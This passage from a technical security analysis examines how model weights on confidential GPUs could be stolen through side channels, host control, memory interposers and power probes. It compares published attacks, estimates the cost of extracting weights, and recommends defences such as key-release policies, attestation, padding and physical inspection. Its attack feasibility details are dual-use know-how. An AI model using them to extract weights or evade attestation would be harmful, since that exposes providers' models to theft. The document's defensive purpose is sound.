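That estimate assumes each weight needs its own measurements, but a dense model uses all its weights for every token. A recording of one run can therefore contain traces of many weights, and the attacker can reuse the same recordings for each one. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues recorded their 16-bit network only once, with known random inputs. They expect attacking more of its layers would not require more recordings. When they attacked a dense layer, one set of recordings served all its outputs, because every output depends on the same inputs.

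Some of the attacks needed up to 20 million recordings. If a large model takes 47 milliseconds per token, making 20 million recordings at one per token would take about 11 days, whether the attacker wants one weight or all of them. A data-centre GPU would probably need more recordings, but the measuring time still would not grow in proportion to the number of weights.

The computing time needed to extract a model's weights grows with the model's size. The analysis in *BarraCUDA* took about six minutes per 16-bit weight. If it used one GPU, 70 billion weights would need 7 billion GPU-hours. *NVBleed* cites a training run for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that used 2,048 GPUs for 21 days, or about 1 million GPU-hours. The GPUs differ, so the comparison is rough, but stealing the weights this way would take thousands of times more computing than training a similar model.

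Spreading the analysis across many machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the total amount of work. The attacker also has to work through the layers in order, because the inputs to each layer depend on the weights in earlier layers. A mistake in an early layer would spoil the predictions for later ones.

Analysing each weight a hundred times faster would reduce the total to 70 million GPU-hours, which is still about 70 times as many as the LLaMA run used. Extracting only the 42 million LoRA weights in the example would take about 4 million GPU-hours even at the published speed. A well-funded attacker could afford that, but nobody has shown that the measurements work on a data-centre GPU, and a language model's fixed token inputs remain an obstacle.

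An attacker can also keep recordings until better analysis is available. At the sampling rate in *BarraCUDA* and one byte per sample, 20 million recordings of 47 milliseconds each would fill about 9 petabytes per probe. Storing that much data is expensive, but a large organisation could afford it.

### What a leaked architecture is worth

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes four kinds of copy:

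- An **exact** copy has the same architecture and the same weights.
- A **functionally equivalent** copy gives the same output for every input.
- A **high-fidelity** copy matches the original's answers on the inputs that matter, including its mistakes.
- A **high-accuracy** copy performs the task well, whether or not it agrees with the original.

An attacker who learns only a model's architecture still has to train it. As a check on their compression method, Brown and colleagues filled their model's architecture with random weights and gave it the same retraining as the compressed model, on about 1 billion tokens. It scored 25.6% on MMLU, about what guessing achieves on a test with four options. The original model had been trained on 7 trillion tokens.

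A rival might instead train a substitute on the victim model's answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an attacker with such a copy can escape the original's access controls and usage limits, and fine-tune the copy for harmful purposes. Most of the evidence suggests that the substitute doesn't need the same architecture as the victim, so a leaked architecture may not make this attack more dangerous.

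*Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (2024) found that, for image-recognition models, using the victim's own architecture for the substitute helped relatively little. ResNet101, a more complex network, did as well or better. *Marich* (2023) found a similar pattern with two much simpler models. A convolutional network could copy a logistic regression without losing accuracy, but a logistic regression copied a convolutional network poorly. *Survey* (2021), a review of how models leak information in use, also describes methods that need only query access to the victim and assume nothing about its architecture.

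An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore often choose a substitute that is larger than necessary. This is affordable for a small image network but may not be for a language model, because a substitute twice the necessary size costs far more to train and run. None of these studies tested a model with tens of billions of parameters, so they probably understate how much knowing the architecture would help someone copy one.

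Knowing the architecture can also help with attacks on the model's behaviour or its data. Maia and colleagues built substitute models from the architectures they recovered, then used them to find inputs that also fooled the original. For language models, *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) studied an attacker who copies a model and uses the copy to infer people's private attributes. The attack was less effective when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, but it still leaked a lot of private information.

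A partial leak of the weights may be more useful to an attacker than the architecture, because it gives training a head start. *DeepSteal* (2021) used weight information stolen from a computer's memory to train a substitute for the victim model. Even an incomplete leak could therefore harm a provider.

If a model's architecture is already public, a rival learns almost nothing new from a side channel that reveals it. The leak might identify which public model a company has fine-tuned, which helps an attacker looking for the LoRA weights. If the design is private, a rival can learn how many layers or experts the developer chose after expensive experiments, and roughly what the model costs to run, but not the training data or training method. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture as a secret in its own right, which makes sense for a private design.

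In both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. A provider estimating the risk to its weights should make the same assumption, because the 400 bits that describe the architecture are too few to keep secret with any confidence.

### The attacks compared

In the table below, "demonstrated" means that researchers obtained the result against a system using confidential computing with a GPU. "Plausible" means that the condition the attack needs could still exist on such a system, but nobody has published a successful test. "Blocked" means that a correctly configured confidential GPU removes that condition.

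In *NVBleed*'s test between virtual machines, the spy could not create contention with the victim, so it relied on the NVLink counters. The verdict on the attack therefore depends partly on those counters, since blocking them would remove the only route that worked between virtual machines in that study.

| Study | What it recovered | Hardware | Condition needed | On a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
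| Gu, Valdez and colleagues | Timing and some types of driver commands | H100 in confidential mode | Control of the host | Demonstrated |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys from Intel machines, other keys from AMD machines | Servers with DDR5 memory | Memory interposer and control of the host's kernel | Demonstrated for passing attestation, plausible for stealing weights |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Users' prompts | Intel TDX server without a GPU | Control of the host and a known vocabulary | Plausible, because the tokenizer usually runs on the CPU |
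| Maia and colleagues | Architecture of image networks | Several GPUs | Sensor beside the power cable | Plausible |
| Xiao and colleagues | Approximate architecture | Five RTX cards | Antenna within a few metres | Plausible, but probably harder on a server |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | 9,564 parameters on one board and 316 on another | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Close probe and known architecture | Plausible for some weights |
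| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | 288 weights of a small network, and partial information on three weights of a language model | Jetson Orin Nano and RTX 4090 | Probe or antenna, with chosen inputs or known neighbouring weights | Plausible for some weights |
| Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Visible differences between four programs | Two V100s | Spy on a linked GPU | Plausible only if customers share NVSwitches |
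| *NVBleed* | Which of 18 applications was running | P100s and V100s | Spy on a linked GPU, or readable link counters | Plausible only if customers share NVSwitches |
| Dutta and colleagues | Which of six programs was running, and the size of one layer | Eight P100s | Spy that can reserve memory on the victim's GPU | Blocked between VMs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole image models, including weights | Three consumer cards | Unencrypted PCIe traffic | Blocked |
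| Song and colleagues | Length of answers, and some refusals | Server with several GPUs | Spy on another GPU, and no bounce buffer | Probably blocked while the bounce buffer is in use |
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Size of one layer | GPU shared under MPS | Spy that can read performance counters | Blocked |
| Wei and colleagues | Design settings of three networks | GPU shared by two virtual machines | Old driver that allows counters | Blocked |
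| Kim and colleagues | Model's name, from a list of 20 | Three RTX cards | Spy that takes turns on the GPU | Blocked between customers |
| Zhang, Allen and colleagues | Signals through a shared TLB | GPU divided with MIG | Programs in two partitions | Blocked |
| Gu, Levine and colleagues | Signals through a partitioned cache | GPU divided with MIG | Spy in another partition | Blocked |
| Miao and colleagues | Model's name, from a list of 12 | A100 divided with MIG | Readable PCIe traffic figures, and a model that swaps weights | Blocked as tested |
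| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Model's name and number of tokens | GH200 divided with MIG | Spy that shares the victim's driver | Blocked |
| Yuan and colleagues | Weights for substitutes of small models | AMD server, mostly simulated | Model running on the CPU, and readable ciphertext | Blocked while the whole model runs on the GPU |

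## Choosing protections and checking that they are on

Most attacks that remain plausible on a confidential GPU require the host's privileges, a sensor near the machine, or both. A model owner should therefore decide first who will hold the hardware, because that choice determines how effective the later protections can be.

### Who holds the hardware

In the introduction to its reference architecture, NVIDIA compares three ways to supply a model. The provider can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API, hand over open weights, or send an encrypted model to confidential GPUs in the customer's environment. NVIDIA presents only the third as protecting both the model and the customer's data.

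With an API, the provider controls the machines, the power supply and the room, so a customer can measure only the answers it receives and how long they take. The provider loses customers whose data can't leave their premises, and it still has to guard against its own staff. An API also doesn't stop a customer from training a substitute on the model's answers.

### A dedicated node

If the weights do leave, the next choice is whether other customers may use the same machine. Kaiser argued at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 that sharing is the root problem. Each tenant (customer) can attest the resources it was given, but not the silicon and control plane that all tenants share. The shared silicon includes caches, buses and links. The control plane is the software that manages a Kubernetes cluster. Its single scheduler decides where every tenant's work runs, so it can place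 an attacker next to a victim.

Kaiser counts 39 named attacks and vulnerabilities since 2023 across seven shared layers, and none against separate chips such as Apple's Secure Enclave. He concludes that each tenant should have its own server and its own control plane.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes an attack from a browser tab, one on RISC-V chips and several escapes from ordinary Linux containers, and the totals on a later slide add up to 37. Kaiser also counts no attacks on AWS's Nitro system, but a count of zero can mean that a system is designed to stop fewer kinds of attack. He notes that Nitro has a different threat model, in which customers trust the operator.

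Asking who carries out each attack is more useful. In BadAML (2025), one of Kaiser's own examples, the host hides a small program in the hardware description it gives a VM at start-up. The VM's kernel runs the program, which then alters private memory. According to Kaiser, attestation stays valid and the operator needs only the command line that starts the VM.

| Attack on Kaiser's slides | Who carries it out | Does a dedicated node stop it? |
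|---|---|---|
| NVBleed | A program on a linked GPU | Yes, if no other customer is on the links |
| TDXRay | The host | No |
| HyperTheft | The host | No |
| BadAML | The host | No |
| TEE.fail | Someone with physical access who also controls the host's kernel | No |
| ModelSpy | Anyone with an antenna in range | No |

In TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues gave their attacker the host's power to block pages of memory, which the host keeps even when no other customers share the processor. Kaiser, however, describes TDXRay as an attack by a co-tenant on the same processor. Kaiser concedes that physical access remains a risk on a dedicated node, and BadAML shows that the host's software remains a risk there too.

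A dedicated node therefore protects against other customers but not against the operator. It can also double the cost of hosting a model that needs only four GPUs on an eight-GPU server, unless the provider has enough demand to run two copies. If a model needs eight GPUs and the operator will only dedicate a whole 72-GPU rack, the cost is nine times as high.

The provider also can't verify remotely that the node is dedicated. In the Kubernetes version of its threat model, NVIDIA trusts the platform operator for "correct scheduling mechanics". The provider therefore relies on the operator to keep other customers off the node, even though it doesn't trust the operator with its weights.

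### The GPU generation and the size of the model

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models on confidential GPUs, points out that only Blackwell and later GPUs encrypt NVLink. This favours Blackwell for any model that needs several GPUs.

Blackwell cards differ, though. The RTX Pro 6000 in NVIDIA's validated on-premises set-up uses memory chips outside the processor, and NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that the card encrypts the data it exchanges with them. A provider should ask whether this encryption is deterministic, because TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption of CPU memory. According to the notes, the card also does not support key rotation in this mode. If that is still true, the provider cannot make power analysis of a session key harder by replacing the key more often.

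In that set-up, NVIDIA gives each VM a single card, which has about 96 gigabytes of memory according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples does not fit. Storing its weights at one byte each instead of two would make it fit and avoid swapping layers over PCIe.

Operators have fewer options when a model is too large for one server. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, as unsupported in its confidential modes. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* excludes multi-server inference on platforms that do not support running it confidentially.

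Estimates of how much confidential mode slows a GPU workload vary. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for the confidential computing vendor Phala, found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. However, language-model serving with Intel TDX lost between 13% and 27% of its throughput, compared with the 1.0% to 7.5% that NVIDIA reported for its own benchmark. Yin and Wang attribute the loss to the connection between the VM and the GPU, where secure copies queue behind one another and even small transfers have a fixed overhead. The workloads differ, so a provider should measure the slowdown on its own.

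Confidential mode slows servers more when they load models frequently. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), servers that often switched between models had 45–70% higher throughput with the mode off.

### What the key-release policy should require

The key-release policy is the provider's main control after the hardware leaves its hands. It should require:

- the full confidential mode, which rules out DevTools mode
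- evidence from both the CPU and the GPU
- approved firmware and driver versions
- an approved VM image and approved launch settings
- a machine on the provider's own list

Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together because the GPU depends on the CPU's protected area to establish trust in the GPU and manage its data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can decrypt the weights inside a protected area in debug mode can probably also decrypt them outside it.

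The policy also has to reject old software. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware and driver. NVIDIA does not support downgrading an HGX Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, but the hardware may not prevent it.

Old VM images are as dangerous as old firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, in which an attacker starts a retired image with a known flaw. If the policy still approves that image, the key server releases the key and the attacker uses the flaw to reach the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises preserving the earlier reference values when an image changes, so that the operator can return to the previous image. A provider can keep those values, but should withdraw approval for the old image if it has a security flaw.

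**Where the key server sits.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

| Location | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account with the cloud company that hosts the model | Convenient, often with built-in checks on attestation | Anyone who can edit the policy, including an attacker who takes over the account, can obtain the key |
| A machine the model owner controls | The cloud company can't edit the policy | The owner has to secure the server and check attestation reports correctly |
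| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves it | Harder to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

They also warn that the guarantee fails if another party controls the key server and only software policies protect the keys. In NVIDIA's key-release flow, the provider uploads its keys to an "on-prem" key-management system. If the suspected thief is a customer who administers that system, the customer may not need a side channel. The provider should run the key server elsewhere, or at least keep sole control of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.

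### Testing the policy

A provider can test the policy with a harmless sample key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists cases where the server must refuse to release the key, including a GPU in the wrong mode, an unapproved image, a changed number of virtual CPUs and expired attestation data. The provider should run the GPU test twice, once with confidential mode off and once in DevTools mode. Passing these tests does not rule out BadAML, because the hardware description it abuses is not among the launch settings NVIDIA lists.

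Later checks should come from inside the VM. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* explains that the host is untrusted, so the GPU mode it reports proves little. The reply recommends re-attesting the GPU periodically while the model runs, which can catch a change of mode.

Strict attestation policies sometimes reject machines that haven't been compromised. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation can fail because one measurement doesn't match, and the workaround begins with fully stopping the VM. An operator under pressure to restore service may ask the provider to ignore that measurement. The provider should decide in advance who may approve such an exception.

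In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, a VM fails to decrypt the model at start-up if the provider has disabled its key. But a VM that is already running has the decrypted weights, so disabling the key may not affect it until it restarts. Forcing daily restarts would shorten that delay but also give the operator a new chance each day to record the weights loading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server offline except when the service needs it.

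### Limiting telemetry

NVIDIA's validated set-up disables remote login to the VM and its administrator shell, keeps users' content out of the key-release service's logs, and restricts outgoing connections to the few services that the VM needs. These limits also block the easiest ways for a planted program to send out the weights. The drawback is that engineers cannot log in to diagnose a fault.

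The provider attests the settings inside the VM image but not the operator's firewall, so the VM should block unwanted connections itself. The operator also owns the management controller and the power meters. A contract can limit how often these devices record and who sees the results, but checking that the operator complies requires an inspection.

### Padding, fixed batches and noise

Padding adds the least overhead when the VM applies it only once, such as when loading a model. Suppose the VM uses dummy data to pad a 140-gigabyte model to 160 gigabytes. Loading then moves 14% more data, which takes about a third of a second longer at the 58 gigabytes per second that Song and colleagues measured without encryption. If the stored file has the same padding, the host can no longer match the exact size to a published model. The VM should send a few large blocks of equal size, because the fixed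 overhead that Yin and Wang found would add up over many small blocks.

Hiding the pattern on NVLink costs far more because the GPUs pay for it with every token. In the earlier 80-layer example, the gaps between exchanges alternate between 13 and 59 microseconds. If every gap lasted 59 microseconds, the total per token would rise as follows:

- now: 80 × (13 + 59) = 5,760 microseconds
- with equal gaps: 160 × 59 = 9,440 microseconds

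The model would take 64% longer, and an observer could still count 160 exchanges and infer the number of layers.

A fixed batch size hides how many people are using the model. If the server always processes 32 prompts and on average 20 are real, dummy prompts fill 37.5% of the batch. Fixing the batch size does not hide the model's layers, since each layer still takes a characteristic time.

Dummy prompts give surprisingly little protection against power analysis. Suppose that an attacker supplies all the real prompts, every prompt contributes equally to the signal, and measurement noise is much larger than that signal. If a share *f* of the batch is dummy prompts, the number of recordings the attacker needs rises from *N* to

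*N′ = N / (1 − f)*

Filling half the batch with dummies therefore only doubles the number of recordings an attacker needs, and it halves the server's room for real work. An attacker who needed 11 days would need 22. Random noise from another source has the same weakness unless it is large compared with the noise already present.

These overheads are estimates, because published measurements of padding or noise on a confidential GPU are hard to find. Researchers have measured some CPU-side defences, such as the tokenizer fix by Hornetz and colleagues, which should add little delay to most prompts.

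### Seals, cameras and inspections

A confidential GPU cannot detect a sensor placed beside it, so physical protections are needed to catch the person who installs it. The right protection depends on the attack. A memory interposer sits inside the server, where a seal on the case or an inspection could reveal it. A magnetic sensor on a power cable may leave no mark, so someone has to see it being installed on camera or find it while it is still in place. An antenna may be outside the room, where only distance and shielding help.

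The provider's key-release log can support these checks. Fitting a memory interposer normally requires switching the server off, and the VM needs the key again when it restarts. An unexplained request could therefore prompt an inspection before the provider releases the key. But an operator can blame a power cut or wait for planned maintenance, so the log cannot prove that nobody tampered with the machine.

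The servers that NVIDIA validated include Dell's Secured Component Verification, which checks a server's parts against a record made at the factory. The check can help detect a substituted part on delivery, but it would miss a clamp around a cable because the clamp is not one of the server's parts.

Alarms need to report to the provider. A switch that detects an opened case is of little use if it alerts only the management controller, which the operator runs.

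### How Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systemic risks, which come from the confidential computing components themselves, from introduced risks, which come from how a company builds its service around them. They class side channels and physical attacks as systemic, along with flaws in chips, drivers and hypervisors. Mistakes in key release, debug settings and software builds are introduced risks.

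For systemic risks, the paper mainly recommends watching for newly published vulnerabilities and installing patches quickly. For models that need the highest security, it cites the research organisation RAND, which recommends employing experts to look for unknown flaws. Patching works for software bugs and some timing leaks, but it can't stop a probe that measures electric current. The paper excludes the links between GPUs, so it gives no guidance on Hopper's unencrypted NVLink.

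RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, both require a protected area that "includes protections against physical attacks". NVIDIA's 2026 threat model excludes all physical attacks, so a provider can't meet this requirement by citing NVIDIA's reference architecture and has to add its own physical protections.

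### What attestation can verify

| Protection | Can attestation verify it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode on, DevTools mode off | Yes | None |
| Firmware and driver versions | Yes | None |
| Padding, batch size and disabled logins | Yes, as part of the VM image | A review of the image's source code |
| A machine on the approved list | Yes | An inspection to show where it is |
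| No other customer on the node or its links | No | Contract and audit |
| Limits on meters and management readings | No | Contract and inspection |
| No interposer, probe or antenna | No | Seals, cameras and inspection |
| Sole control of the key server | No | The provider's own records |

Every "yes" is also reliable only if the CPU's signature is genuine. An operator who has extracted a signing key can forge the answers, so the first four rows depend partly on the physical checks in the seventh row.

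### A cloud provider with audited custody

Suppose a developer rents a dedicated eight-GPU Blackwell server from a large cloud company. The likely thieves are other customers, outsiders who have broken into the host, and dishonest employees. The dedicated server rules out other customers if the contract also covers the NVLink switches. The key-release policy stops an intruder who has only ordinary administrative access.

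Employees are harder to exclude. But TEE.fail needs both physical access and kernel control, and a cloud company can give these to different teams, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. It can also record who opens each server and require a second person to be present.

AWS offers a partial model for such custody. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed its Nitro System to prevent access by its own operators and includes that guarantee in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims in 2023. Outsiders can find such controls difficult to verify, so an independent review is stronger evidence than the company's claims alone. But a review of operator access doesn't establish whether someone could attach a sensor, and its findings cover the system only as it was at the time.

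The developer should therefore ask for regular audits that also cover access to the room, opened servers, stored power readings and the allocation of GPUs, and should keep the key server outside the cloud company's control. The remaining risk is then mostly that employees collude or that the cloud company itself decides to steal the model.

### A customer's own server room

The weights are at much greater risk when the customer is the suspected thief. NVIDIA lists the enterprise that owns the data and the platform operator as separate roles. It trusts neither with unencrypted weights, but it trusts the operator with "correct launch mechanics" and "approved platform operation". In a customer's own server room, one company may fill both roles. That company also writes the prompts, controls the power supply and decides who enters the room.

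Many of the protections then lose their value. A dedicated node adds nothing because the customer is already the only tenant. A list of approved machines does not help when the customer owns them. Dummy prompts delay power analysis by days or weeks, which matters little when the customer has years to carry it out. Blackwell's encrypted links still prevent the customer from reading NVLink traffic, and the key-release policy still stops an administrator who lacks the skill or equipment for a physical attack.

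A contract can forbid tampering and give the provider a right to inspect. However, the customer can record a signal without necessarily disturbing the model and remove the equipment before an announced visit, so the provider may never learn of a breach or be able to prove it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to ensure that stealing data from a protected area is "not an economically or logically viable attack". The equipment for TEE.fail costs very little compared with the value of a leading model, so confidential computing alone does not meet that aim against a capable customer that has the machine to itself.

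The provider can improve its position only by taking physical control away from the customer. It could put the servers in a locked, shielded cage with its own seals, cameras and power equipment, let only its own staff open the cage, and run the key server somewhere else. The customer's data would stay on the premises, but the provider would in effect be running a small data centre there. If the customer refuses or the cost is too high, the provider should offer an API, or send only a model it could accept losing.
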